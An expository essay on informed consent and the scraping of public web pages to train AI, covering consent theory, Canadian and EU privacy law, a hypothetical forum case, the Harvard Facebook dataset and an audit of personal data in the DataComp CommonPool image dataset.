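# Informed consent and the scraping of public personal data to train AI

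## Informed consent and web scraping

Developers train generative AI, software that produces text, images or sound, on enormous collections of examples, many of them copied from public web pages. Many of those pages contain personal data, which is information about an identified or identifiable person (the "data subject"), such as a name, a photograph or a story that neighbours would recognise. Informed consent is permission given voluntarily by someone who is able to decide and knows what they are permitting. The idea developed in medicine, and privacy law in many countries now relies on it too. But people described on a web page seldom learn that someone has copied it for training, and they cannot consent to a use they don't know about. In *Can AI be Consentful?*, Giada Pistilli and Bruna Trevelin (2025) use the term "scope problem" for both this lack of knowledge and the difficulty of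 foreseeing what a model will produce from the data.

### What makes consent informed

To consent is to permit another person to do a particular thing under a particular description, as when a patient agrees to let a doctor examine him for cancer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* treats the term as shorthand for consent that is informed, voluntary and given by someone with the capacity to decide. These conditions can be divided into four elements. The doctor or researcher must explain the purpose, risks and alternatives, and the person must understand the explanation. The person must also agree voluntarily, which threats rule out, and have the capacity to decide, which an unconscious patient lacks. People often receive information without understanding it. Some people who enrol in drug trials, for example, are told that they may receive a placebo but still believe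 that the trial exists to treat them. Philosophers disagree about whether their consent then fails, or whether a clear explanation and a fair chance to understand it are enough.

Doctors long followed the ancient Hippocratic advice to "conceal most things from the patient", and it was in research that this changed. The Nuremberg Code of 1947, written as a standard for judging physicians who had experimented on concentration camp prisoners, made the subject's voluntary consent "absolutely essential" and became the model for later research codes. In the United States, a national commission set out the details in the Belmont Report of 1979, which the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) keeps online as *Read the Belmont Report*. The commission named information, comprehension and voluntariness as the elements of consent, and dealt with capacity under comprehension. It also made investigators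 responsible for checking whether subjects understood, if necessary by a written or oral test, and wanted subjects to be able to ask questions and to withdraw at any time. These duties presuppose that the researcher and the subject meet, or at least correspond.

### Express consent, implied consent and opt-out

Canada's privacy statute for businesses, the *Personal Information Protection and Electronic Documents Act* (2000), or PIPEDA, has examples of more and less explicit consent. Someone who completes and signs an application form that explains what the company will do with the answers gives *express consent*, a clear act directed at that use. Someone who subscribes to a magazine gives *implied consent* to a letter about renewing the subscription. Any subscriber should expect such a letter, so the publisher may infer permission from the act of subscribing. In an *opt-out*, the company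 uses the data unless the person objects. A common example is a box on a form for customers who do not want their name and address passed to other firms. Most people leave the box empty, so the firm passes on their details.

Whether an unticked opt-out box counts as consent depends on the country. Canadian regulators accept it within limits. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Interpretation Bulletin* requires that the information be plainly non-sensitive, that the company state a narrow purpose and bring it to the person's attention when it collects the data, and that objecting be easy. A Canadian court added that consent is not informed if the person did not know they could opt out. The Office wants express consent for sensitive information, which it interprets broadly. Even a visit to web pages about a sleep apnoea device counts as sensitive when an advertiser wants to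 use the visit to target advertisements. More generally, the Office advises companies to obtain express consent and to rely on implied consent only "in strictly defined circumstances".

In the European Union, leaving an opt-out box unticked does not count as consent, because the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the Union's main privacy law, describes consent as "a clear affirmative act". A European company can still offer people an opt-out, but it needs some other legal ground for using their data.

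The disagreement over whether silence can count as consent is older than data protection. Some countries take organs for transplant from anyone who has died without registering an objection, and defenders of the policy call this "presumed consent". Critics call that a fiction. They concede that a patient who holds still as a nurse approaches with a syringe does consent, because both know the convention that gives the silence its meaning, but they argue that no such convention covers a person who never thought about organ donation. Defenders can reply that most people would have agreed if asked, which is a claim about hypothetical consent, not about anything the person did. Or they can drop consent altogether and argue that the benefit to the recipient is huge and the harm to the dead slight. A company that copies public web pages has the same choices. It can argue that people agreed by posting,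 that they would have agreed if asked, or that it doesn't need their agreement, and each claim requires different evidence.

### How a web page becomes training data

Web scraping is the automated copying of content from web pages. A program called a crawler downloads each page on a list of addresses and, if programmed to, adds the links it finds there to the list. Search engines have used crawlers since the 1990s, and most site owners welcomed them because search engines send readers to their sites. Daniel Solove and Woodrow Hartzog, two American law professors, point out in *The Great Scrape* that scraping to extract data benefits only the scraper.

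In a hypothetical case, Ana posts on a public forum about her brother Ben's illness, giving his first name, his diagnosis and the town where he lives. The forum's operator lets anyone read the site without logging in. A crawler copies the page along with millions of others. A dataset publisher releases the copy in a collection, and an AI developer downloads the collection and trains a model on it. Ana and Ben are both data subjects because the post contains information about each of them, but only Ana wrote it.

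The draft *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* divide scraping for AI into four steps. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, adopted the draft for public consultation on 7 July 2026.

1. *Setting criteria.* The collector decides which sources to scrape and what to leave out. It can exclude sites that oppose scraping, for instance through robots.txt, a text file in which a website asks crawlers to stay away from some or all of its pages. Ana's forum is either on the list at this point, or within reach of a link from something on the list, or safe.
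2. *Extraction.* The crawler fetches the page and transfers its content to the collector's storage. If the forum loads older replies only when a reader scrolls down, a crawler can imitate the scrolling. From now on there is a copy of the post that Ana can neither edit nor delete.
3. *Cleaning.* Software removes duplicates, leftover page code and irrelevant material, and puts such things as dates and numbers into a common format.
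4. *Structuring and storing.* Whoever builds the dataset filters out low-quality text and arranges the rest in a form that a training program can read.

Cleaning the data can protect Ben to a small degree. The EDPB recommends filters that recognise personal data by its format, such as telephone and social security numbers. But a sentence about a brother's diagnosis has no distinctive format, so these filters would miss it. A filter for low-quality text would also let it through, because it is well-formed, informative prose.

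The likelihood that the post ends up in a dataset depends on the collector's criteria. In *targeted scraping*, the collector restricts the crawl, for example to pages in one language, on one topic or under one group of addresses. In *untargeted scraping*, the crawler follows whatever links it discovers, so a short starting list can grow to cover a large part of the web. The difference is a matter of how narrow the criteria are, not of the software, and the draft is not entirely consistent about where it falls. It gives "all URLs ending in europa.eu" as an example of targeted scraping, but its description of untargeted scraping includes an instruction to follow every link within the board's own website. A company that sets out to collect patient forums knows that it is collecting stories about illness, whereas one that crawls without such limits may hold Ben's diagnosis without anyone there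 being aware of it. The EDPB counts this ignorance among the risks of untargeted collection.

### Who could have told Ana or Ben

The forum operator was in the best position to tell Ana, because it dealt with her when she opened her account. It could have warned her then, or beside the box where she typed, that outsiders might copy her post to train AI. Some platforms do give such warnings, and others forbid scraping and tell their users so. The operator could not have listed those outsiders, because a crawler can copy a public page without identifying itself, and the developer who eventually uses the copy may not exist yet.

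Telling Ana gets harder with each step after extraction. The organisation behind the crawler has the page, including the forum's address and Ana's username, so its staff could join the forum and write to her, but they couldn't do this for a hundred million posts. The EDPB concedes that informing people individually is often impracticable and sometimes "objectively impossible". The dataset publisher can put its sources online in searchable form, with the dates of collection, which the EDPB regards as good practice. The AI developer can post a notice on its own website and link to the organisation that did the scraping. Such notices are of some use to a person who already suspects something, but Ana would have to know which of many companies to look up. Solove and Hartzog think that general notices on scrapers' websites are practically useless for that reason.

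Ben's position is worse at every point. The forum operator has no account or address for him, and the crawler's operator, the publisher and the developer have only his first name and a town. Ana is the one person who could easily have told him anything, but she knew only that she was posting on a forum. She could have asked Ben whether he minded that, but she could not have asked him about a dataset she had never heard of.

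Nobody had to make a special effort to keep any of this quiet. A web server sends a public page to whatever program requests it, and anyone with access to a dataset can download it as a file. Once Ana had posted, the copying, release and training could all go ahead without anyone having to contact her, and nobody had to contact Ben at all. Older forms of data trading usually involved a seller who could ask for consent. PIPEDA gives the example of a charity that acquires a mailing list and has no practical way to ask the people on it. The organisation supplying the list would be expected to obtain their consent first. With scraping, there may be no supplier to do this. The forum operator did not hand over Ana's post and may have objected to the copying.

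The courts have not given people like Ana and Ben a say either. Solove and Hartzog reviewed decades of American lawsuits over scraping and found that most were between companies, over property and contract, and that the people whose data was scraped were rarely represented.

Responsibility is also divided. Under the GDPR, the main duties fall on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to process personal data. A developer that hires a scraper and tells it what to collect will generally be the controller for the scraping. If a developer instead uses an existing dataset, it is in principle responsible for its own use of the data, while the scraper is responsible for the collection but not for what others later do with the data. The EDPB's draft does not address organisations that scrape only to supply datasets to others and do not intend to train models themselves. The publisher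 in Ana's case may well be one of these, in which case the GDPR still applies to it but the draft offers it little guidance.

### Consent as the rule, or as one ground among several

If nobody asked Ana or Ben for consent, the scraping may still be lawful, depending on the role consent plays in the law. Under PIPEDA, consent is the default. An organisation needs the person's "knowledge and consent" to collect, use or disclose personal information, "except where inappropriate". A Canadian regulator therefore starts by asking whether Ana and Ben consented, expressly or by implication. If they did not, the developer needs an exception that applies.

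European law has not worked this way since at least 1995, as Pistilli and Trevelin note. Consent is one of six grounds for using personal data under the GDPR, and a regulator checks whether the developer meets the conditions of the ground it relies on. The EDPB thinks consent will most probably not be available for scraping, because the scraper has no direct relationship with the people concerned. Private developers mostly rely on legitimate interest instead, which requires that the use be necessary and that the person's own interests not outweigh the developer's. So a developer who never asked Ana needs an exception in Canada, but in Europe can still rely on one of the other five grounds if it meets the conditions. To use Ben's diagnosis, the developer also needs a separate exemption, because the GDPR generally prohibits the use of health information. Most American state privacy laws follow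 neither pattern. According to Solove and Hartzog, they let people opt out of the sale or sharing of their data and require an opt-in for sensitive data.

The Canadian and European systems may soon move closer together. On 15 June 2026 the Canadian government introduced a bill to replace PIPEDA's privacy rules, and the Parliament of Canada's *C-36* (2026) listed it at second reading in July. Fasken's *Bill C-36* (2026), a law firm's analysis, describes the new regime as still consent-based, but MLT Aikins' *Implications of Canada's proposed privacy overhaul Bill C-36 for organizations*, another firm's analysis, says it would add an exception for "legitimate interests" similar to the European ground. In Europe, the member states agreed on 21 October 2026 on a position for amending the data protection rules, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). The German news site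 KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) reports that their text would amend the GDPR to state that developers may process personal data to build and run AI on the basis of legitimate interest, without consent. Many developers already rely on this basis, but its legality has been in dispute. The member states' position is not yet law, because the European Parliament expects to settle its own in February 2027 and the two must then negotiate.

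## Why consent requires knowledge, and whether posting in public supplies it

A statute can excuse a developer from asking Ana for permission, but that doesn't mean she gave it. Pistilli and Trevelin, who wrote their chapter at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, think that people in her position have not given permission. The first part of their scope problem concerns people who don't know that someone is using their data. The second concerns people who do know, because a company asked them, but can't foresee what a generative model will produce from it. The chapter also describes two other problems, which are that nobody can easily remove their data from a trained model and that agreeing today can narrow a person's choices later. Those are difficulties for someone who has consented, so the first question is whether Ana did.

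### The argument in steps

Pistilli and Trevelin put the point about knowledge in a sentence. Written out, the argument runs as follows.

1. A person consents to a use of their data only if they know of that use under some description.
2. Consent to something under one description does not automatically extend to it under another.
3. Most people whom scraped pages describe know at most that others can read the page.
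4. So, unless something extends their consent from reading to training, they have not consented to training.

Two lines of argument challenge the seemingly obvious claim that consent requires knowledge. One is Taylor's, in *Informed Consent, Autonomy, False Beliefs, and Ignorance*, which argues that neither ignorance nor false belief makes a person's decision less autonomous. If so, a patient who misunderstands an operation may still have chosen it for herself, and Ana's decision to post was entirely her own, however little she knew about crawlers. But she made no decision about training, so Taylor's argument does not apply to it.

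Alexander, Hurd and Westen (2016), in *Consent Does Not Require Communication*, hold that consent is simply an attitude, which can exist without being communicated. A forum member who has read about AI training and privately welcomes it would then have consented, even though no developer could know. On this view, consent requires no visible act, but it still requires knowledge, because nobody welcomes a thing she has never thought of. That knowledge can be very vague. Someone who puts a photograph online with a note that anyone may do anything with it consents to uses she has never imagined, because she knows of them under a general description. The premise requires only "some description" in order to allow for such cases.

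Whether a person has consented to something depends on how it is described. Oedipus agreed to marry Jocasta, but he did not agree to marry his mother, although Jocasta was his mother. Philosophers call such attitudes "referentially opaque". O'Neill (2001), in *Informed Consent and Genetic Information*, applies the idea to medicine. A patient who consents to a genetic test may not have consented to receiving bad news if no one explained what a positive result would mean. More generally, O'Neill argues that consent to a proposal does not carry over to its logical implications, causal consequences or more specific aspects. Manson and O'Neill (2007), in *Rethinking Informed Consent in Bioethics*, argue that informed consent can never be fully specific or explicit.

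People may be able to read Ana's post and companies may be able to copy it to train a text generator, but she agreed only to people reading it. Taken strictly, though, the principle implies that she agreed to hardly anything. She never considered whether a retired plumber in Leeds could read the post on a train, yet nobody thinks he needed further permission. O'Neill partly accepts this consequence, writing that "rather little can be legitimated by appeal to consent". But a usable argument needs a way to distinguish the plumber's reading from the AI developer's copying.

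### What fixes the scope of a consent

Dougherty (2021), in *The Scope of Consent*, tries to give an account of the scope of consent, which is the range of actions that a consent permits. Woodard, in *Review of Tom Dougherty, The Scope of Consent*, illustrates the question with an owner who lets a friend stay in her summer house while she is away. Does her consent also permit the friend to bring a partner, or a dog?

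Dougherty thinks that when a person's private intention conflicts with the public meaning of her words, the public meaning determines what she has consented to. Suppose a homeowner tells a friend, "Please, bring your dog!", believing the dog is a golden retriever when it is a Labrador. She has still permitted the friend to bring the Labrador, even if she privately wanted no Labradors in the house. Such mistakes are part of why Dougherty rejects the view that consent depends on what the homeowner privately intended to permit, and also the view that she must have communicated that intention to the friend as well.

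Evidence takes the place of intention in Dougherty's principle, which Ichikawa (2022) quotes in full in *Abstract Methods, Duties of Care, and the Scope of Consent*. The principle sets three conditions. The giver must have consented and not revoked that consent. The evidence available to the receiver must sufficiently support the interpretation that the giver intended the consent to apply to this action. So must the evidence the receiver would have after making any enquiries they had a duty to make. Conventions, earlier dealings between the two, and what the receiver knows about the giver all count as evidence, provided that both must reasonably accept that they are relevant. How much evidence is enough depends partly on how bad a misunderstanding would be.

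Training falls outside Ana's consent if private intention fixes the scope of consent, because she intended nothing about training. It also falls outside if she must communicate that intention, because she sent developers no message. On Dougherty's view, the available evidence has to support the developer's reading of her consent. The forum is open to everyone, which is good evidence that she meant strangers, including the plumber, to read the post. But it is poor evidence that she meant companies to train on it, and almost no evidence if she wrote in 2012. The post also contains a diagnosis, so a misunderstanding could do her serious harm. A developer that can't write to a hundred million people may have no duty to ask them, but it would still need enough evidence of Ana's consent, and being unable to ask her doesn't add to the evidence it already holds.

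Ichikawa finds it strange to make evidence part of what consent is. Suppose a patient agrees to a biopsy in faltering English. On Dougherty's principle, the patient may have consented only after the doctor looks into how the patient speaks, even though the patient has done nothing more. Ichikawa would rather say that the patient either consented or didn't, and that a doctor who operates without checking wrongs the patient by being careless. The difference is small for Ana, because a developer who never checked either lacks her consent or was careless about whether she had given it.

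Woodard's objection matters more here, because Dougherty's principle depends on which evidence it is reasonable to accept, and the two sides of a dispute will usually disagree about that. A developer may think that posting on an open page shows a willingness to share with anyone, including machines, while Ana thinks it shows that she wanted to reach other families. The right answer can also change over time, because conventions are evidence. If everyone came to know that text on open pages ends up in language models, a person who then posted might permit training without wanting to, much as the owner of the summer house permitted the Labrador.

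The premise that most people know no more than that others can read the page is a claim about particular people at particular dates, and surveys can test it. A programmer who posts on a forum in 2026 very probably knows that developers scrape forums. Her knowledge removes one obstacle to consent, but it is not consent, just as a traveller who knows there are pickpockets in the station has not agreed to lose her wallet. If Ana learns about scraping in 2026, she can delete a post she wrote in 2012, but she can't take back the copies, and her new knowledge is not evidence of what she permitted in 2012.

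### Posting as implied consent

Defenders of scraping may argue that consent to being read extends to training, because anyone who posts on an open page has chosen to give the text to the world and so has agreed to any lawful use of it. OpenAI made a legal version of this argument in Canada.

The argument is partly right. Ana did choose to post in public, since she could have sent an email or joined a password-protected forum. Implied consent is also real but, like the magazine subscriber's, it covers only what the person should expect. We can infer from Ana's conduct that she expected readers, and probably search engines. To infer consent to training as well, the developer has to rely on her not having objected.

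O'Neill calls this kind of argument "too capacious". It may imply that people consent to everything they do not actively oppose. People fail to object for many reasons, including idleness, cynicism and an awareness that objecting has drawbacks. Often they haven't noticed what is going on, and a crawler collects their posts without giving them any visible sign.

The word "lawfully" causes another problem. Where consent is the legal default, as in Canada, a reuse may be lawful only because the person consented to it. Saying that Ana consented to all lawful reuse then assumes what it was meant to prove. Where the law allows other grounds, as in Europe, the reuse may be lawful without her consent, and the developer then doesn't need to claim that she gave it.

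### Consent to uses that nobody has thought of yet

Biobanks, which store tissue samples and health data for research, pose a stronger challenge. Donors commonly give broad consent to future studies that nobody has yet designed. If broad consent is enough for the use of blood and genetic data, it seems too strict to require that Ana knew about generative AI.

In 2001, when large genetic databases were new, O'Neill observed that people could not be expected to grasp all that such a database might hold about them, and that they could give only minimally informed consent to its uses. She suggested splitting consent into two stages. The public would first consent to a whole system for collecting, storing, using and disclosing data, and individuals would then give a more limited consent to particular acts within that system. The deCODE project in Iceland, which linked health records with genetic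 and genealogical data, used a process of this sort, though critics objected to how its public stage was conducted. O'Neill also wanted individuals to have simple ways to check that what they agreed to is what happens.

Broad consent can be respectable, but a biobank donor knows that the biobank exists and that someone is asking her for a sample. She has at least a vague description of what will happen, and she can say no. Ana had none of this, and neither she nor Ben could check on a dataset they didn't know existed. A parliament might conceivably supply O'Neill's public stage by passing a law about AI training, but the individual stage would still be missing.

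The comparison with biobanks is damaging, however, on the other part of the scope problem, which is foreseeing what a model will produce. Pistilli and Trevelin imagine a voice actor who lets a company use her recordings in a text-to-speech system for audiobooks. The same model could produce hate speech, political endorsements or financial advice in her voice. They conclude that informed consent is impossible because nobody can foresee enough.

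This standard is too strict. Surgical patients cannot foresee every consequence either, and Manson and O'Neill argue that more specific consent is not always ethically better. The actor doesn't need a list of every sentence the model might produce. She needs to know what kinds of speech it will produce and have some way to hold the company to them. An endorsement falls outside her permission simply because she agreed to something under a different description. SAG-AFTRA, the American actors' union, has made agreements with the voice companies Replica Studios and Narrativ that give performers some say over the use of their voices. Pistilli and Trevelin question how much these agreements will protect anyone, but their concern is with the terms and enforcement.

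Their example of the retailer Target is harder to answer. Target's algorithm inferred that a customer was pregnant from purchases such as unscented products, vitamins and cotton balls. A father complained that his teenage daughter was getting advertisements for baby products, and later found out that she was pregnant. A shopper who had agreed to let Target analyse her purchases would be unlikely to guess that cotton balls could reveal this. She would be unaware of a whole kind of result, and the more such kinds there are, the less broad consent is worth. A company that knows of them can at least tell the people whose consent it seeks, but it can't tell Ana if it never contacts her.

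### What people would have said

Another reply is that most people would have agreed if asked. In a case of Dougherty's, a car's owner is quite willing to let others use it but has never said so, and a stranger breaks in, drives it around and brings it back. Ichikawa agrees with Dougherty that the stranger acted without consent, and that private willingness is therefore not enough. Alexander and colleagues would have to say that the owner did consent, since they hold that consent is just an attitude. But even on their view, the person must actually have the attitude. Ana has none towards training, and predicting what she would think if asked doesn't show that she has one.

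Predictions of this sort do sometimes justify acting. Doctors operate on an unconscious patient on the assumption that the patient would want them to, and this is justified because they can't ask and the operation is for the patient's own good. A developer can argue that asking Ana is hardly more feasible, but it can't plausibly claim to train the model for her sake, even if she later uses it and finds it helpful.

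It is also unclear what question we should imagine asking. Ana might gladly let her post help a program answer questions from other worried families, but refuse to let any company that downloads a file keep her brother's diagnosis. Both could accurately describe the same use, so O'Neill's point about descriptions applies to imagined consent as much as to real consent. And even if seven people in ten would say yes, a developer would still not have permission from the other three.

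### Learning from what anyone may read

A developer can make a stronger argument without claiming that people agreed. Readers learn from web pages all the time without asking the writers or the people they write about. A medical student who reads Ana's post and remembers it has done nothing wrong, so the developer can argue that a company shouldn't need permission to have a program learn from the same page.

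This reply does not rebut the numbered argument, which concluded that most people have not consented. The developer accepts that conclusion and says it doesn't matter. A company may also argue that people did consent, but that is a separate defence.

O'Neill's account of why consent matters seems to help the developer. According to the abstract of *Some Limits of Informed Consent* in the Diversity Reading List, the assurance consent gives people that no one is deceiving or coercing them is a stronger reason to take it seriously than its support for individual autonomy. A crawler neither deceives nor coerces Ana, so any complaint she has must be about something else, such as where her words have gone.

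Sociologists debated this question well before it was raised about language models. In September 2008, a team from Harvard and the University of California, Los Angeles released "Tastes, Ties, and Time", a dataset drawn from the Facebook profiles of an entire first-year class at an unnamed American college. Zimmer (2010), a critic of the project, reports in *But the data is already public* that research assistants looked up each of the 1,640 students in March 2006 and saved what they could see. They could view 1,446 profiles, found another 152 that were closed to them, and could not find the remaining 42 students. The team planned to repeat the process every year until 2009, and it added the college's housing records. Facebook, the college and a Harvard ethics committee all gave permission, but nobody asked the students for theirs.

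The team removed names and made other researchers promise not to identify anyone. Without opening the dataset, Zimmer still worked out within about a week that the college was Harvard. The freely downloadable codebook gave the size of the class and listed degree subjects, such as Organismic and Evolutionary Biology, in a combination that only Harvard offered. It also showed that the class had just one student from each of Delaware, Louisiana, Mississippi, Montana and Wyoming. Anyone who knew which student came from Wyoming could have found that person's entry, which might include political views and sexual interests. Zimmer did not try to identify individual students. The team stopped approving requests for the data in October 2008, and the dataset was still offline in May 2010.

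Jason Kaufman, who led the project, defended it by asking whether a researcher taking notes on passers-by in a public square would need their consent. He also said, "our dataset contains almost no information that isn't on Facebook". Zimmer gives two answers, only one of which applies to AI training on open web pages.

The answer about access does not apply to Ana's forum, which has no barrier like the one on Facebook. The research assistants belonged to the same college network as the students, and Facebook let people show a profile to their own network and hide it from everyone else. The assistants could still see the profiles of students who chose that setting, and they put those profiles into a file for outsiders. So for an unknown number of students, the information had never been public in Kaufman's sense.

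The public square is also a bad comparison. Someone on a bench sees whoever happens to walk past and learns roughly their age and sex. The team set out to record every member of a known group year after year, including their friendships, politics and home states, and to match all this with where they lived at college. A web crawl is similar, except that it usually doesn't target a particular group. The Harvard case is worse in one respect, because the team already had the students' email addresses. The college had provided them to help the team find the students' profiles, and the team could have used them to ask everyone for consent in an afternoon. Zimmer's argument has a weakness too, since he infers what the students expected from how Facebook worked, without having asked them.

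### Contextual integrity

Zimmer draws on philosopher of technology Helen Nissenbaum's theory of how someone can misuse information that is already public. In *Privacy as Contextual Integrity*, Nissenbaum (2004) argued that every social setting has norms about what information people may gather there and where they may pass it on, and that surveillance in public violates privacy when it breaks those norms. *Privacy*, part of the social research textbook *Bit by Bit*, gives an example. Many people wouldn't mind if their doctor shared their records with another doctor, but would mind if the doctor sold the same records to a marketing company.

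Nissenbaum (2019), in *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, defines privacy as the appropriate flow of personal information, which has little to do with secrecy. Describing a flow requires five parameters: whom the information is about, who sends it, who receives it, what type of information it is, and the terms on which it passes (the "transmission principle"). Nissenbaum uses court records to show what is wrong with the idea that "public is public." People once had to visit the courthouse to read a paper file. When a court puts the same file online, the words stay the same, but who receives them and on what terms may both change. The flow of Ana's post changes in a similar way.

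| Parameter | The post on the forum | The post in a training dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Ben and Ana | Ben and Ana |
| Sender | Ana | The crawler's operator, then the dataset publisher |
| Recipient | Forum members and passing readers | AI developers |
| Type of information | A diagnosis, a first name and a town | The same |
| Transmission principle | Each reader visits the page, and Ana can edit or delete it | Companies copy it in bulk, and Ana has no control over the copies |

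The next step, according to Nissenbaum and Shvartzshnaider in *Privacy in Context / Interactive Glossary*, is to compare the flow with the norms of the setting. Zimmer (2005), in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity (Part 2)*, explained that the theory's early form had two kinds of norm. One covered what information is appropriate in a setting, and the other covered how people may share it further. Breaking either is enough for a violation. People discuss diagnoses on patient forums, so if anyone broke a norm by copying Ana's post into a dataset, it was a norm about sharing it further.

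Under this theory, the developer is right that information often flows properly without consent. Tax authorities require people to report what they earn, and few people think this violates privacy. The theory also implies that notice and a chance to refuse don't make every practice acceptable. So a defender of Ana can agree that the medical student needs no permission, but deny that this shows the developer needs none.

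The usual objection is that such norms are vague or simply follow whatever people have got used to. Nissenbaum (2015) concedes part of this in *Respecting Context to Protect Privacy*, calling "context" a "mercilessly ambiguous" term, and rejects several readings that businesses had put forward. If a company's business model defined the context, respecting context would only require the company to do what suits its business. Nissenbaum argues that the word should mean a social domain with its own purposes, such as health care or education.

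Diamantis, in *The Danger of Contextual Integrity*, doubts that this is enough, and imagines a neutral judge trying to apply contextual integrity. The theory's supporters have compared Google's search engine to a public library, which keeps its readers' searches confidential. But libraries also ask for proof of identity before they lend a book, so Google could use the same comparison to justify demanding a driving licence from everyone who searches. Companies can also change their practices gradually, until people expect what they would once have resented. The theory does let a judge weigh a flow of information against wider moral values and the purposes of the setting, so the judge need not simply follow custom. Diamantis replies that the list of values is long and unranked, and that a judge could use it to defend almost any result.

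Ana's forum is an example. One might say that families tell these stories to help one another, and that selling a model trained on them has nothing to do with that purpose, or that a model which answers medical questions helps more families than the forum ever did. Both are fair descriptions of what the forum is for. Dougherty's account of scope has a similar weakness, because it too relies partly on convention, and developers who scrape for long enough help to create the convention. Contextual integrity is useful for identifying what has changed between the forum and the dataset, but much less useful for reaching a verdict that both sides would accept. It is far easier to settle whether anyone told Ana about the training.

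### Ana, who posted, and Ben, who did not

Ana consented to strangers reading her post. On any of the accounts of scope, that consent covers the plumber, and quite likely the search engine that led him to the forum. It doesn't cover training if she wrote the post before she could have known of the practice. A post she writes today is a less clear case, because she may know that developers scrape forums. If the forum also warned her next to the box where she types, the case for implied consent would be about as strong as it can get. Even then, she might have had to choose between accepting the warning and losing the only place where she could talk to people in the same position.

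None of this applies to Ben. He did not post, so he did nothing that could imply consent, and he never gave broad consent either. Ana might guess what he would have said, but a developer who knows only his first name and town can't. Of the four replies, only the claim that nobody needs permission to learn from a public page has any force in his case.

Ben's lack of consent does not by itself show that someone has wronged him. O'Neill discusses a young person who tests positive for Huntington's disease, an inherited illness, and so learns that a parent who has no symptoms yet will develop it. The parent never consented to being tested and may have preferred not to know. But if relatives had to agree first, they could stop people from finding out about their own health. Similarly, if Ana needed Ben's consent to mention his illness, he could veto her account of her own life, and biographers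 and journalists would face the same problem.

Ben's complaint is therefore better put in terms of where the information went. If he told his sister in confidence, she may have broken a norm between them by telling the forum, and the crawler then spread the diagnosis further. If he was telling everyone he met, he has less to complain about. The developer doesn't know which of these happened. Even if Ana had ticked a box agreeing to AI training, she could have consented only for herself.

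## Whose data is in the CommonPool dataset

Ana and Ben are invented, but anyone can check whether a real dataset contains people in their position. In *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems*, Hong, Hutson and colleagues (2025) checked DataComp CommonPool, a collection of 12.8 billion captioned images from the web. Researchers had already searched text collections for personal information, though Subramani, Luccioni and colleagues (2023) noted in *Detecting Personal Information in Training Corpora* that little work had been done on the subject.

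### Why the builders released it, and how they made it

A group of researchers released CommonPool in April 2023 as the raw material for DataComp, a contest in choosing training data. Entrants all train the same kind of model with the same code, and compete only over which images to train it on. Ilharco (2023), one of the organisers, argued in *Announcing DataComp* that datasets rarely got the attention that model designs did, and wanted researchers to improve them together in the open. The contest needed data that every entrant could obtain and that nobody had tidied much, so the team kept its processing to a minimum "to provide a blank slate for participants". The team also offered smaller versions so that someone with a single graphics processor could take part.

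CommonPool's builders found the images through Common Crawl, a non-profit organisation that crawls the web and publishes snapshots of it. They extracted links to images from the snapshots of 2014 to 2022, along with the descriptions that websites attach to images for people who cannot see them, which became the captions. They downloaded 16.8 billion images, discarded those that software flagged as explicit or toxic, removed copies of pictures they needed for testing models, and kept 12.8 billion. They also ran a program that marked the position of every face it detected.

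CommonPool's builders published a table of links, captions and technical details, without the images. To get the images, a user runs a script that downloads each one from the website hosting it and blurs the marked faces. The builders expected the images to include people but did not notify them. Hong and colleagues quote the builders' warning that "it is highly likely that there is sensitive data in the dataset".

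### Searching a thousandth of the pool

CommonPool's 12.8 billion images are too many for anyone to look through, so in April 2025 the auditors downloaded the smallest version, a random sample of 12.8 million. About a fifth of the links no longer worked. One program read any text inside the remaining images, and another searched that text and the captions for details such as names and card numbers. The second program often mistook random digits for account numbers, so the auditors checked what it flagged by eye and counted only what they could confirm.

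This makes the finds reliable but the counts low. In a test on 100 images, the text-reading program recognised only about 68 per cent of the words, and the auditors ran their text searches mainly in English. They therefore treat their totals as minimums.

To estimate how many CVs the whole dataset contains, the researchers searched their sample for terms such as "resume" and "curriculum vitae". They found 3,770 candidates and were able to download 3,634. Removing illegible documents, obvious fakes and images that weren't CVs or cover letters left 805. They then looked for each person online and kept the 168 documents that matched a LinkedIn profile, news article or similar page under the same name on at least three points, such as job title, city and year of graduation.

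The sample is a thousandth of the pool, so the 168 CVs in it suggest about 168,000 in the pool. A different random sample would have contained slightly more or fewer. The standard error of a count like this is roughly its square root, which is 13 here, or 13,000 after scaling up. A 95 per cent confidence interval extends about two standard errors each way, from roughly 143,000 to 193,000. Hong and colleagues used a wider interval, 136,000 to 200,000, because they were making several estimates at once, which raised the chance that at least one would be wrong. In the first version of their paper, released in June 2025, they gave the minimum as 142,000. It fell to 136,000 because they widened the interval, and the count of 168 did not change.

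### What was in the sample

Most of the 168 CVs included a telephone number, an email address or both, and 112 included a physical address. Some also listed a date of birth, a passport or driving licence number, a religion, a disability or a criminal record. The CVs came most often from India and the United States, and a substantial number came from the European Union.

The auditors found credit cards showing the full number and security code, driving licences, passports, American social security numbers and birth certificates. They did not estimate how many such documents are in the whole pool. Most of the birth certificates belonged to celebrities, and some American states publish birth certificates anyway. In 142 cases a full name appeared with the person's race or ethnicity, religion or sexual orientation, though some of these people were famous and the fact was common knowledge.

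CommonPool also includes images of children. One picture showed a child unconscious in a hospital bed, and the caption gave the child's full name and condition. Hong and colleagues altered details in their examples so that readers could not trace anyone. They also estimate that between 272,000 and 358,000 images come from websites certified under American rules on children's privacy, but only 14 of the 315 such images in their sample showed a child's face.

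Some of the information was stored in the image file rather than shown in the picture. Cameras can record a photograph's location in the file, and the download script saves this along with the image. About 102,000 images in the sample had a location field. The auditors re-examined 5,000 of them and found an exact latitude and longitude in 28.6 per cent, and about 6 per cent of those files also contained a full name. Many people don't know that their photographs carry such data, so they may not have known they were publishing it.

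### The faces that escaped blurring

Before the release, the builders tested their face-detection program and found that it caught about 90.5 per cent of the images with faces. Amazon's commercial program, Rekognition, caught 93.75 per cent. The auditors ran Rekognition on 100,000 random images and found 1,445 in which it detected a face and the builders' program had not. On inspection, 854 of these showed real people, 357 were drawings and 234 had no face in them. At that rate, the builders' program would have missed about 109 million images of real people in the whole pool, with an interval from 100 to 119 million.

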